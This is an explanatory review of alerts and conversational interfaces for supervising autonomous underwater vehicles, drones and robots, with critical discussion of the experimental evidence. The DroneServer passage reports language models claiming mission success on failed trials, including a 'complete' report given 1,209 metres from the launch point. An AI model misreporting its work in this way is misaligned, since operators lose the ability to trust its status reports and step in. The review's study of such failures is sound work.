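Messages can do least to make up for the operator's passive role, because an operator who reads the reasons for a decision still hasn't made it. The software could ask the operator to choose between finishing the survey and returning early, but that changes who does the work, and sharing work has its own drawbacks. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone.

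## When does an alert help, and when does it distract?

Software that warns an operator about failing thrusters can make two kinds of error. A miss is when it stays silent about a failing thruster, and a false alarm is when it raises an alert about a healthy one. An alert about a failing thruster is a hit, and silence about a healthy one is a correct rejection. These terms come from signal detection theory, which describes how well a detector, human or machine, distinguishes signals from noise.

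Suppose the software raises an alert when the thruster draws more power than usual for its speed. A strong water current also increases power use, so no threshold separates every fault from every current. A threshold of 10% above normal will catch nearly all weak thrusters but also trigger alerts in many currents. A threshold of 40% will avoid most of these false alarms but miss faults until they are severe. Because moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, the designer needs better evidence to reduce both, such as a separate measurement of the current.

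### Why most alerts can be false

When faults are rare, even a detector that sounds accurate can produce mostly false alarms. Say the software checks the thruster once a minute and a fault is present in 1 of every 200 checks. The software detects 95% of faults and raises a false alarm in 5% of the checks on a healthy thruster. In 20,000 checks, there will be 100 with a fault and 19,900 without. The software will raise 95 true alerts and 995 false ones, so only about 9% of its alerts will be true:

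P(fault given an alert) = (0.95 × 0.005) ÷ (0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.995) ≈ 0.087

The operator of this vehicle would get an alert about every 18 minutes. More than nine in ten alerts would be false, but an operator who ignored them all would miss 95 real faults. The absence of an alert is much more reliable, because only 5 of the 18,910 checks that raise no alert miss a fault.

Better detection would hardly raise the share of true alerts, which would be only 9% even if the software caught every fault. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise it to 49%. The software could also wait for two positive checks in a row before sending an alert. If a fault lasted through both checks and errors in one were unrelated to errors in the next, about 64% of alerts would be true, but they would come a minute later and the software would miss a few more faults. In practice, a current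 that causes an error in one check will probably cause one in the next, so the gain would be smaller.

### How errors change an operator's behaviour

Someone who has heard many false alarms may respond slowly to the next alert or ignore it, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. If the software has missed faults, the person supervising it has reason to keep checking the readings when there is no alert, which takes attention away from other work. The researcher Joachim Meyer called acting on an alert "compliance" and trusting silence "reliance". His use of "reliance" is narrower than the sense in "over-reliance", which covers both.

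If compliance and reliance were independent, false alarms would weaken only compliance, and misses would weaken only reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes a test of this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to control a drifting ball while watching a gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. The researchers had deliberately made the gauge hard to read.

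One group had no help, and the other three heard warnings from a synthetic voice. One aid was always right. The other two were right in 60% of the 80 trials, and their 32 errors were all false alarms for one aid and all misses for the other. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

When the voice correctly reported a fault, students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond. Students with the perfect aid took 0.41 seconds, and those with no aid took 0.91 seconds to notice similar faults. The students who had heard false alarms were apparently checking the gauge before they acted, but they still agreed with about a third of the false alarms. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its rare alerts in 0.37 seconds, so misses had not made them doubt the alerts.

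False alarms also changed what students did when the aid was silent. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a fault, so students using it could have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert. But they controlled the ball worse than students with the perfect aid, even in trials where the aid was correctly silent, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* and found that pilots also looked at the gauges more when false alarms were frequent. Wiczorek and Meyer found in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* that, when the risk was high, people with false-alarm-prone systems re-checked more often after both alarms and silence.

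One explanation from Dixon and colleagues is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. A student who hears a warning and sees a normal gauge knows at once that the aid is wrong, but may never find out about a miss. People who notice false alarms may decide that the aid is generally poor, without working out which of its outputs they can still trust.

The researchers concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses. This is plausible when operators can check for themselves and a slow response does little harm. The conclusion doesn't follow for an underwater vehicle with a leaking battery compartment, where the operator can't see the leak and one miss could lose the vehicle. Faults also occurred in half of the experiment's trials, so 56% of the false-alarm-prone aid's alerts were true. Operators would probably trust an aid less if only 9% of its alerts were true, but the experiment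 didn't measure how much less.

### Alerts with degrees of certainty

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so an operator can't tell a near-certain fault from an unlikely one. A graded alarm has three or more stages, each indicating a different likelihood that something is wrong (Balaud and Manzey, 2015).

In the thruster example, the designer could split the 1,090 alerts into two levels. Suppose a stricter threshold marks 80 of the real faults and 100 of the false alarms as "urgent". About 44% of the urgent alerts would then be true. The other 910 alerts, labeled "check when free", would include 15 real faults, or under 2%. The operator would know which alerts justify dropping everything else, even though the detector is no more accurate.

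An alarm with more stages gives more information about how likely a problem is, though people may not use the extra information. According to Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), earlier research had found that people told true alerts from false ones better with three-stage alarms than with an on-off alarm set to a low threshold. They compared both types with a four-stage alarm, and suspected that people might simplify their decisions by treating two of its low-likelihood stages alike.

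An alert's urgency depends on how serious the problem would be as well as how likely it is. A 2% chance that the hull is flooding deserves a faster response than a 44% chance that a camera lens is dirty. An operator who sees a single colour-coded level can't tell whether severity or likelihood produced it.

### What an interruption costs

Even a true alert interrupts the operator, who has to leave one task and later return to it. The Northwest Airlines crew whose take-off warning failed in Detroit had been working through a checklist when air traffic control called with new taxi instructions. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, recounts that the crew finished the conversation but did not resume the checklist, so the flaps stayed in the wrong position.

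People who do remember to return to the interrupted task are often slower at first. An operator who is comparing two return routes when an alert arrives may need only ten seconds to deal with it, but then has to remember which route looked better and why. The alert therefore disrupts the operator's work for longer than the ten seconds spent handling it.

McFarlane distinguishes four ways of timing an interruption:

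- Immediate: the software interrupts at once, and the operator must deal with the message before continuing.
- Negotiated: the software signals that a message is waiting, and the operator decides when to open it.
- Mediated: a separate program judges how busy the operator is and holds the message until a better moment.
- Scheduled: messages arrive at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

To compare them, McFarlane had 36 people play a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building. Each diplomat had to bounce safely three times. The interruptions were small shape- or colour-matching puzzles that covered the game while it kept running. Every trial lasted four and a half minutes and included 59 jumpers and 80 puzzles.

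Negotiation gave the best performance overall. Immediate interruption was slightly better for getting the puzzles done promptly, so McFarlane recommends it where small delays are critical. The differences could be large. Out of 118 jumpers in each condition, one participant saved 80 with no interruptions, 65 with negotiated ones, 46 with either immediate or mediated ones, and 39 with scheduled ones.

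These results favour letting operators choose when to open a message, but the experiment was far busier than most supervision, with a puzzle every 3.4 seconds on average. The mediator was also crude. It counted the jumpers on the screen and gave no sign that it was holding puzzles back, so its poor results are weak evidence about software that understands the operator's task. *A framework for context-sensitive coordination of human interruptions in human-computer interaction* reports that a more elaborate mediator significantly shortened the time people took to resume their main task.

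A good mediator would wait for a natural break, such as after an operator has approved one route and before they start on the next. Cummings (2004) points out in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* that this is difficult because planning and evaluating are mostly invisible to a computer. An operator who hasn't touched the mouse for a minute may be idle or thinking hard.

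Holding messages back can also reduce awareness. Cummings gives the example of a missile controller whose software hides a conversation about minor weapon faults on another ship because it seems irrelevant. If the controller's own ship then fails and another has to take over, the controller won't know which ship is fit to do so. On an underwater mission, a withheld report of a slight current might seem unimportant until the battery starts to run low.

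Operators also need help to catch up after an interruption. McFarlane cites earlier work on brief advance warnings, reminders of the unfinished task, and tools for reviewing it. A display of recent changes would be one such review tool. After five minutes dealing with vehicle 2, an operator might see that vehicle 4 has finished its search, vehicle 5 has left its track, and vehicle 6 has not reported since 14:10. The display is quicker to read than a full log and shows changes that the current map can't, such as a detour that has already ended. But the operator still has to work out which changes matter and whether they are connected.

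### When messages take over the job

Messages can also distract an operator from something more important. Cummings noticed this in a simulation of the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a missile that controllers can redirect in flight. Forty-two Navy participants monitored missiles on a map and redirected them when the situation changed. A chat window delivered status reports and questions from superiors, such as how many targets the missiles had already destroyed. The researchers used the questions to measure workload and situation awareness.

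Participants in Cummings's study were told repeatedly that redirecting missiles came first and answering chat questions came last. Many still answered all the waiting questions before attending to urgent redirections. Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still responding to a chat message ten seconds after the system notified them that a missile needed redirecting. Chatty participants tended to have lower performance scores (a correlation of −0.29).

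Cummings calls this analysis exploratory because it wasn't part of the original design. The correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in performance, and it doesn't prove that chatting lowered scores, since people who were struggling with the missiles may have turned to an easier task. If each of the 42 people had contributed only one score, a correlation of this size would fall just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, so the reported p-value of 0.008 probably reflects several sessions per person.

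The observation is still a reason for caution about conversational interfaces. Answering a question in a chat window has a clear end and gives a small sense of completion, which monitoring a map does not. The episode also shows how measuring awareness can reduce it. Someone who answers every question correctly but leaves a missile on the wrong course would look well informed in the chat record.

The number of messages matters even if each one is useful. Suppose an operator supervises six vehicles, each vehicle sends 20 messages an hour, and each message takes 15 seconds to read and deal with. The messages take 6 × 20 × 15 = 1,800 seconds, or half of every hour. If returning to the previous task takes another five seconds each time, the total rises to 40 minutes.

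The remaining time also comes in small pieces. Messages arrive every 30 seconds on average. If they arrive at random, there is a 39% chance that at least one more will arrive during the 15 seconds the operator spends on a message. In a real mission they will often bunch together, because a single change in the current may affect several vehicles at once. Six separate alerts about that change take 90 seconds, while one message naming all six vehicles might take 20.

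### Sight, sound and touch

Multiple resource theory, developed by Christopher Wickens, predicts that two tasks interfere less when they draw on different senses. For example, an operator studying a map may notice a spoken alert or a vibration without looking away, whereas a text message competes with the map for visual attention.

The senses an alert uses affect how quickly people respond and how annoying they find it. Pandey reviews studies of self-driving cars in which requests for the driver to take over worked best when they combined sight, sound and touch, and worst when they were only visual. Warnings that used more senses also struck people as more urgent and more annoying, so combining all three suits emergencies better than routine updates.

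Speech can name a problem, but it takes time to hear and is gone once spoken. Text stays on the screen, so an operator can read it later or check a number again. Vibration is private and hard to miss, but people can learn only so many patterns. In Pandey's study, drivers who were playing a game learned five patterns, felt on the upper arm, for hazards such as an accident or a closed road. Drivers who received these cues identified an average of 4.33 of the five hazards and looked up 36 times, while those without cues identified 3.25 and looked up 134 times.

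Most of this gain may have come from recognising the signal. Each vibration stood for one hazard, so a driver who remembered the code could name the hazard without understanding anything about the traffic. Drivers' predictions of what would happen next clearly improved for only one of the five hazards, the closed road. The cue for roadworks, which some drivers confused with the cue for an animal on the road, brought no clear improvement at any level. Timing also differed, because the cued drivers got their hint several seconds before the screen went blank.

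In Wang and colleagues' study of vibrating vests, the 18 participants monitored the ground vehicle and the drone with screens only, with the vest only, and with both screens and vest. Each person completed three trials in each of the six resulting conditions.

A beep announced the danger in every condition. Up to three other vehicles or drones then closed in at 15 metres per second from about 50 metres away. The vest had 40 vibrating points. Those on the back showed each threat's direction, and for the drone, those on the front showed whether the threat was above or below. Participants took as long as they liked, then reported how many threats there were, where they came from and in what order, and rated their awareness on SART.

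With the screens off and only the vest working, the average SART score rose from 21.3 to 23.7 for the ground vehicle and from 16.0 to 21.5 for the drone. Workload ratings hardly changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that touch alone is enough for hazard awareness in this kind of supervision.

The parts of the SART score suggest a more cautious reading. For the drone, the total rose by about 5.5 points, but 3.3 of those came from people rating the situation as less demanding, and only about 2 came from people rating their own understanding higher. The pattern for the ground vehicle was similar. Across both vehicles, the vest alone didn't significantly improve ratings of understanding compared with the screens alone, but the vest and screens together did.

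People may find a situation less complex when they can see less of it. Participants had to search four camera views for threats when the screens were on, but felt at most three taps from the vest when the screens were off. Without the screens, they couldn't notice anything the vest didn't signal, so they had little reason to suspect they were missing something. If a fourth drone had approached without triggering a vibration, people relying on the vest might have felt just as well informed.

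A more favourable possible explanation is that people really did know the number, direction and order of the threats better from the vest than from the cameras, since the vest supplied exactly the facts they had to report. The accuracy of their spoken reports could show whether this is true, but Wang and colleagues don't give it. The vest also never missed a threat or raised a false alarm, so nobody had to decide whether to believe it.

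### Asking for help only when help is useful

Most of the alerts described so far report that something is wrong. A robot could instead ask for attention only when a person is likely to improve the outcome. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* with Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot.

Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a Spot robot while it explored an outdoor site. They watched its progress on a map and could send it to a chosen point if it got stuck. They also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected, which often took their attention off the map. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one with no alerts, one with alerts based on fixed rules, and one with alerts from a learned policy.

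Under the fixed rules, Spot raised an alert if it moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or explored no new ground for ten seconds. The researchers trained the learned policy on records of simulated missions. They rewarded it when the robot made progress and when someone's help got the robot moving again. They penalised it for alerts that led to useless help, and for unanswered alerts when the robot managed by itself. In effect, the policy learned to raise an alert when the robot was unlikely to recover alone and a person could probably help.

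| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | none | 47% | 63% |
| Time to recover after an alert | none | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With learned requests, the robot explored 14% more ground and interrupted people 37% less often than with fixed rules. Workload was significantly lower than in either of the other sessions. The differences in recovery time and trust could be due to chance. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate that useful alerts fell from about eight per session to seven, while alerts that achieved nothing fell from about nine to four.

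An alert counted as useful if someone intervened and the robot then made progress. Because the robot might have made progress anyway, the researchers replayed 40 situations in simulation, with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help, so the interventions were useful in the simulation.

Jiang and colleagues showed that better-chosen alerts can improve a team's work, but they didn't measure situation awareness. Participants said they most welcomed alerts while they were busy with the photographs, because they no longer had to keep watching the robot. But if they watched it less, they could know less about where it was and what it had been doing when the next request came.

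Selective requests also change what an operator can infer from silence. With fixed rules, an operator who hears nothing can assume that the robot is moving and finding new ground. With learned requests, the robot may be stuck and silent because the software predicts that a person couldn't help. Even if that prediction is right and an interruption would be wasted, an operator planning the rest of the mission still needs to know that the robot has stopped. A quiet "stuck, trying another route" note on the map would tell them without demanding a response.

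## How does a conversational interface report on an autonomous mission?

Software has to receive data from the robot, store it and turn it into words before it can display a note such as "stuck, trying another route". These steps are easiest to follow in MIRIAM, a chat interface for underwater vehicles, because its designers wrote the rules by hand. Researchers at Heriot-Watt University built it with SeeByte, the company that makes Neptune. *MIRIAM* (Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2017) describes a chat window where an operator can type questions while watching a vehicle's track on SeeByte's mission map beside it.

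### From a battery reading to a sentence

Suppose an operator with two vehicles in the water types "What is the battery level of vehicle0?" and then "What about vehicle1?"

MIRIAM answers questions from a database rather than sending them to either vehicle. It regularly requests the latest status from Neptune and stores it in the database, along with the mission plan and a time-stamped record of events.

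A parser first converts the question into a form the software can use, in effect a request for the battery level of vehicle0. MIRIAM takes the vehicle's name from the mission plan, so programmers don't have to add every new vehicle to a dictionary. The second question doesn't mention batteries, so the parser keeps the earlier request and changes only the vehicle. It handles pronouns similarly, for example when a question about "its" completion time follows "Where is Vehicle0?"

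A component called the Interaction Manager then applies rules to choose a reply. If the request is unclear, it can ask the operator to clarify. Otherwise, it can look up the value. Finally, a language generator puts the value into a ready-made sentence, such as "The battery level is 62 percent". The template can't make up a number, but it will repeat a wrong or outdated one.

MIRIAM's first test with a real vehicle revealed problems that had not appeared in simulation. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues, 2018) describes the test, a seabed survey in a Scottish sea loch. A robot boat relayed the vehicle's acoustic messages to shore over WiFi. The acoustic modems could send at most 13.9 kilobits per second.

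The operator on shore could follow the survey and ask about it, but had to use SeeByte's separate interface to give commands. MIRIAM relayed the mission plan and objectives correctly, but the real vehicle formatted its messages differently from the simulated ones, which affected the GPS location. The simulator had also treated vehicles as always connected to WiFi, so MIRIAM's code for finding available vehicles wasn't written to handle an intermittent link.

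### An alert that nobody asked for

An alert skips the parser because there is no question to interpret. When new data meet a condition the designers chose, the software selects a message and fills in a template. In the sample log, the result is "AUV1 reports battery levels below 50%".

MIRIAM pins critical alerts to the screen while the rest of the conversation scrolls away, so an operator who was busy with another vehicle can still find them later. But a pinned alert that the battery is "below 50%" doesn't show whether the charge has since fallen to 40% or 20%.

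The operator in the log responds to the alert by asking for a reminder to have maintenance check the battery, and MIRIAM confirms the request. Such a reminder could help after an interruption like the one that made the Detroit crew forget their checklist, but only with tasks the operator has already thought of.

### WITAS and conversations about commands

An earlier system, WITAS, let an operator talk to a small robotic helicopter, mainly to give it commands. The helicopter was simulated in the tests. *Multi-tasking and Collaborative Activities in Dialogue Systems* (Lemon, Gruenstein and colleagues, 2002) explains how the system linked the conversation to the helicopter's plans.

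A command such as "go to the tower" added an entry to an Activity Tree, which the dialogue software and the helicopter shared. The helicopter's planner divided the activity into steps, such as taking off, and the tree recorded whether each step was active, complete, failed, suspended or cancelled. If the operator asked what the helicopter was doing, WITAS could therefore answer, "I am searching for a red car and flying to the tower". A second tree tracked separate threads of conversation, so the operator could ignore a question, give a new command and return to the question later.

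When an activity's status changed, WITAS added a possible report to an agenda. It then removed reports that were out of date or irrelevant to current activities, and combined similar ones. Urgent warnings, such as low fuel, always passed the filters.

WITAS tracked the helicopter's goals, so it could connect what the helicopter was doing to the command that prompted it. But according to Robb and colleagues, its dialogue software depended heavily on one particular system. MIRIAM can work with any vehicle that runs Neptune, but Neptune may change a vehicle's objectives during the mission without a command from the operator.

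### Questions outside the system's coverage

Rule-based systems can answer only the kinds of questions their designers anticipated, and often only if the wording was anticipated too. In 2018, Robb and colleagues tested MIRIAM with 16 people who worked on SeeByte's original interface. MIRIAM responded appropriately to 86.4% of valid, correctly spelled queries. The figure fell to 84.0% when the researchers included misspelled queries, and to 78.8% when they also included questions outside its subject area.

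These figures describe a hand-written parser from 2018, used by people who already knew the vocabulary. They also count a wrong answer and an admission of not knowing as the same kind of failure, although an operator can see the admission and may not notice the wrong answer. One participant struggled to rephrase a question that MIRIAM had not understood. Another asked what a "general electric fault" was and got no explanation, so the team added definitions to later versions. How well MIRIAM understood these people does not show whether it helped them keep track of the mission.

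Hockey, Lemon and colleagues (2003) tested WITAS with 20 novices in *Targeted Help for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, although Robb and his coauthors later wrote that nobody had evaluated it with human subjects. When the system couldn't understand a request, some participants saw only "not recognized". Others heard what the system had picked up, which part had caused the problem and a similar request that would work. For example, someone who asked the helicopter to fly between the hospital and the school might hear the suggestion "fly to the hospital".

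On the first task, 45% of the people without this help gave up, compared with 11% of those who had it. The groups were small, so these figures represent about five people and one person. The study measured task completion, not situation awareness. A suggested rewording could also change a supervisor's question. Someone who asks "Is the battery draining too fast?" and accepts the suggestion "What is the battery level?" will get a number but still won't know whether the drain is normal.

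### What a large language model changes

A large language model is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text and generates replies piece by piece. It can usually interpret a question such as "How's the second one doing for power?" without a rule written for that wording. But its training data contain nothing about today's mission, so other software has to supply the facts.

One approach is to put current mission data in the prompt, the text that a language model receives before it replies. *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution* (Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan, 2026) describes COLA, a system that does this for supervising three drones with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. Each prompt includes the drones' current state, the conversation so far, the available functions and the rules for using them. The model must return commands, an error message with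 a request for clarification, or a conversational reply, in a format that the software can check. Operators can open any exchange in the chat log to see the exact prompt and output, so they can check whether a battery level in a reply came from the data or was made up.

The other approach is to let the model request facts when it needs them. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes DroneServer, which offers 98 "tools", or functions that a model can ask the software to run. To answer a question about the battery, the model requests the relevant tool. The software runs it and adds the result to the conversation, and the model writes a reply. DroneServer stores incoming drone data, so it can return a recent reading without contacting the drone again.

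Software can check a model's tool calls more easily than its written statements. In one set of simulated flights, models made 14,769 tool calls. Four named tools that didn't exist, and the software rejected them. But if a model writes "the battery is fine" without looking up the battery's status, there is no function name for the software to check.

A model can give a false report even when it uses real data. Of 1,037 scored DroneServer trials, 123 failed, and in 62 of those the model reported success. In 30 of the 62, it was repeating a false success message from the server. In some of the other failures, a tool had returned "success" to mean that the drone had accepted a command, and the model went on as if the drone had arrived. In one closing message, the model said the mission was complete but gave a position 1,209 metres from the launch point.

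Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the component that keeps track of a mission should also report its status. DroneServer can do this for long flights with a tool that returns the current status and full event history. In one simulated survey, they shut down the program that had started the mission. The drone reached four more planned points before a replacement program connected, and the server recorded all four. A fixed script controlled this flight. When language models supervised long missions, only three of nine trials succeeded.

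### Which recent systems have operators tried?

Camera images are too large to send continuously from a whole fleet of cars. Instead of about 25 megabytes of images, *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sends a language model about 40 kilobytes of data on the road, nearby objects and the car's planned path. The model describes the scene, evaluates the plan and rates from 0 to 10 how urgently a person should intervene. The car's own software detects the objects, so if it misses a pedestrian, the description will too.

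FleetAgent took an average of 4.4 seconds to respond, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 60 metres. The same delay would hardly matter for an underwater vehicle that reports every five minutes. FleetAgent's urgency rating was too low, or more than two points too high, in 12% of test cases. That figure combines missed emergencies with unnecessary warnings, which have very different consequences.

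Two underwater projects use language models in simulation. *Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an interface for ship-hull inspection that interprets instructions and summarises feedback during and after a mission. In *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (2026), a model starts a vehicle's behaviours through standard robot software, so the behaviours can be tracked and cancelled.

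*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes spoken or drawn instructions for a swarm of drones, plans the mission and gives feedback as it proceeds. Compared with command-based interfaces, the system cut task time by about 64% and workload ratings by about 43%, but neither figure measures situation awareness.

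| System | Test | Evidence about operators |
|---|---|---|
| COLA, Ludwig and colleagues | Simulation and four live flights; the handover from pilots to software failed in two | Observations during flights, but no operator study |
| DroneServer, Ramos Silva and Burke | Simulated and real flights | None; the tests used prepared prompts |
| FleetAgent, Peng and colleagues | 1,982 examples based on recorded driving | None; an operator study is still to come |
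| Hull inspection, *Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning* | Simulation with prepared tasks and queries | None from these tests |
| Drone swarm, Ji and colleagues | Simulated search and rescue | Task time, success and workload |

COLA's failed handovers show why live tests with operators matter. The software did not take control when commanded because its safety checks failed, possibly due to a discrepancy in the reported altitude. The operator kept repeating the command, and Ludwig and his coauthors concluded that the interface needed clearer confirmation and another way to take control.

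### Old readings and missing reports

Suppose vehicle1 sent its last battery reading, 48%, at 14:00, just before the link dropped. If the operator asks at 14:20 for the battery level, a simple template will reply "The battery level is 48 percent", presenting the old value as current. The chat window may add to the confusion by showing 14:20 beside the reply, which is the time of the answer rather than the reading. Replying "48% at 14:00, 20 minutes ago" would avoid the problem.

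A language model could make the same mistake by repeating a reading from earlier in the conversation instead of requesting a new one. It also can't work out a reading's age unless the software supplies both the time of the reading and the current time. In DroneServer's tests, models without a clock had to hold a simulated drone steady for about ten seconds. They came within two seconds of the target in only 26 of 110 flights, and the holds lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend adding a time stamp to every reading that a tool returns.

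Requesting new data can help when the software can communicate with the robot. *A Modern System Recipe for Situated Embodied Human–Robot Conversation* (Lee, Gillet and colleagues, 2026) describes a home robot with one tool for getting a current camera image and another for searching saved views of the room. A saved view may show where someone's keys used to be, so the robot needs to look again after things have moved. An underwater vehicle that has lost its link can't send a new reading.

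Missing reports are harder to spot than old ones. Some software treats anything absent from its records as false, which programmers call the closed-world assumption. If the operator asks whether vehicle1 has had any faults since 14:00, this software will answer "no" both when nothing went wrong and when no reports arrived. The assumption is reasonable for a complete list of airline bookings, but unsafe for a vehicle that may have been out of contact for twenty minutes.

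Software can also hide missing data by substituting an invented value. When a drone's battery gauge wasn't calibrated, DroneServer sometimes reported an made-up estimate of 10%, and some models refused to fly because of it. A different fault could have disabled the server's rule for sending a drone home when its battery fell to 0.25, meaning 25%. One version of the drone's software reported a 77% charge as 77.0 instead of 0.77, so without a correction, the reading would never have reached the threshold.

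When the link returns, delayed reports may arrive out of order. If a thruster fault from 14:03 reaches the database after a speed warning from 14:10, sorting by arrival time will make the fault look like a consequence of the slowdown, when it may have been the cause. *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (Celi, Zacchini and Ferri, 2026) suggests that language models could help operators reconstruct such sequences, but warns that they are weak at reasoning about time and cause. It recommends using them to summarise records and suggest explanations, while existing safety checks continue to govern the vehicle's actions. The paper is a proposal and does not test whether operators would diagnose faults faster.

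For the question about faults, a safer reply at 14:20 would be "No faults reported up to 14:00. No data received since then."

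## Does adding a conversational interface improve situation awareness?

An accurate reply such as "No data received since then" is useful only if it leaves the operator better informed than the map and status table would. One way to test this is to have operators supervise some missions with a chat window and others without one, then hide every display and ask them about the mission. Published tests come close to this, but most lack either a comparison without the messages or awareness questions that people could answer. So far, there is better evidence that messages help people act in time than that messages help people know what is going on.

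### Sixteen experts and one mission

Robb and colleagues tested whether operators have better awareness with MIRIAM, the chat interface for underwater vehicles, than with a map display alone. All 16 participants worked for SeeByte, which makes the map display, and had helped develop it. The researchers avoided novices, who would probably have relied on the chat because the map was unfamiliar.

But experts are scarce, and two groups of eight would have revealed only a very large effect. Given how much scores varied in the study, the groups' averages would have had to differ by about 17 percentage points to give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The researchers therefore gave everyone both the map and the chat, and looked for correlations. They could also have had each person supervise two missions, one with the chat and one without. That design needs fewer people because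 it compares each person with themselves.

Participants watched a recording of the map display during one simulated mission. The chat beside it worked live but could report only what had happened up to that point in the recording. The researchers played the recording at eight times normal speed to shorten the session and make the mission harder to follow.

The experimenter paused the mission at set points to read out eight questions, one at a time. Some questions tested perception, such as where the vehicle was. Others tested comprehension or projection, such as whether the vehicle had enough battery to reach the recovery point. "Don't know" counted as a wrong answer. After each reply, participants said whether they had got the answer from the chat, the map display or both.

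On average, they answered 85.2% of the eight questions correctly, and nobody got fewer than five right. They named the chat as a source for an average of 6.3 answers and the map display for 3.9, with some answers coming from both. Robb and colleagues had not expected people who built the map display to rely more on the chat.

People who used the chat for more of their answers also tended to score higher on situation awareness. Robb and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure spatial imagery, a preference for thinking in diagrams and layouts. Participants with a strong preference used the chat less and scored lower. When the researchers controlled for spatial imagery, the rank correlation with the awareness score was 0.72 for chat use and −0.58 for use of the map display. They took this as good evidence that adding chat supports situation awareness, whatever a person's cognitive style.

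### What the correlation leaves open

Nobody did the task without the chat, so we can't compare the 85.2% with a score from the map alone. These experts might have scored 70% or 90% that way.

Participants also chose where to look. Suppose the experimenter asks how much of the mission is complete, and the chat gives a percentage while the map shows only a track. Someone who asks the chat gets it right and counts as a chat user, while someone who estimates from the track gets it wrong and counts as a map user, even though both may have followed the mission equally well. Alternatively, people who had followed the mission closely may have known better what to ask. Either explanation would produce the correlation without the chat having improved anyone's understanding.

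The negative correlation for the map display adds little evidence. Both counts come from the same eight answers, so someone who named the chat more often would usually have named the map less often. The correlation of 0.72 is imprecise because it comes from only 16 people, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The scores used to calculate it also ranged only from five correct answers to eight.

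The answers probably didn't come from memory, either. Robb and colleagues describe pauses like those in SAGAT but don't mention hiding the displays, and they allowed participants to take notes. In their conclusions, they describe people being "asked to extract information from the augmented interface", which suggests looking things up. If so, the score shows that experts could usually find a fact while the mission was paused. That is useful to know about an interface, but it is closer to what SPAM measures than to what SAGAT measures.

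"Chat" also covered everything in the window, so a participant who named it might have meant the reply to a question they had just typed, an update from earlier in the mission or an alert still pinned to the screen. Even if the chat did help, the study can't show which kind of message was responsible.

The experimenter's questions gave people a reason to consult the chat, and operators may not use it without such prompting. *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2003 experiment by Fong and colleagues in which people guided a robot through a congested area. The robot could ask the person questions, and the person could ask about its status and progress. Most people answered the robot, though some finished what they were doing first, but nobody asked it anything. They thought they could tell its state from how it was performing,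 but their explanations revealed misconceptions about how it worked.

SeeByte's engineers did like the chat. Eight of the 16 praised how easily or quickly they could get information from it, and five praised its notifications, one of whom said they gave "a good situation awareness throughout the mission", especially in combination with the map. Two engineers thought there was sometimes too much information, although one of them suspected that the speeded-up simulation was the cause. Robb and colleagues acknowledged that novelty may have added to the chat's appeal and planned longer studies to check.

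Even so, they list among their contributions evidence that a conversational agent can improve awareness "over a system that uses graphics alone". A year later, Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019), three of whom had co-written the original paper, cited the work as showing that the agent, alongside a graphical display, "can improve operator situation awareness". Most readers would assume from this that someone had tested operators with and without the agent.

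### Text, voice or no messages

In *Can we talk?*, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2021) compared trials with and without messages from a software "teammate". They added the teammate to a rebuilt version of Endsley and Kaber's simulation, in which coloured boxes of different sizes move towards the centre of a screen. Twenty-four staff and students at Coventry University, none with experience of air traffic control, each completed three ten-minute trials: one without messages, one with text messages and one with the same sentences in a synthetic voice. Each text message stayed on the screen for as long as the voice would have taken to read it out.

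Participants gave instructions by mouse or keyboard and couldn't ask the software anything, so the experiment tested alerts, updates and advice, but not answers to questions.

The researchers also divided the participants into four groups of six, each with a different way of sharing the work:

- Manual control: the person cleared the boxes, and the software only gave warnings.
- Playbook: the person chose which boxes to clear, and the software cleared them. It also acknowledged instructions and suggested how to deal with each warning.
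- Decision support: the software also recommended a strategy for choosing boxes.
- Supervision: the software did everything and reported what it was doing and why, while the person could step in.

Across all four groups, people cleared an average of 13.74 boxes a minute with the voice, about 4% more than the 13.25 they cleared with no messages. The average with text fell in between. The number of points people earned did not differ significantly.

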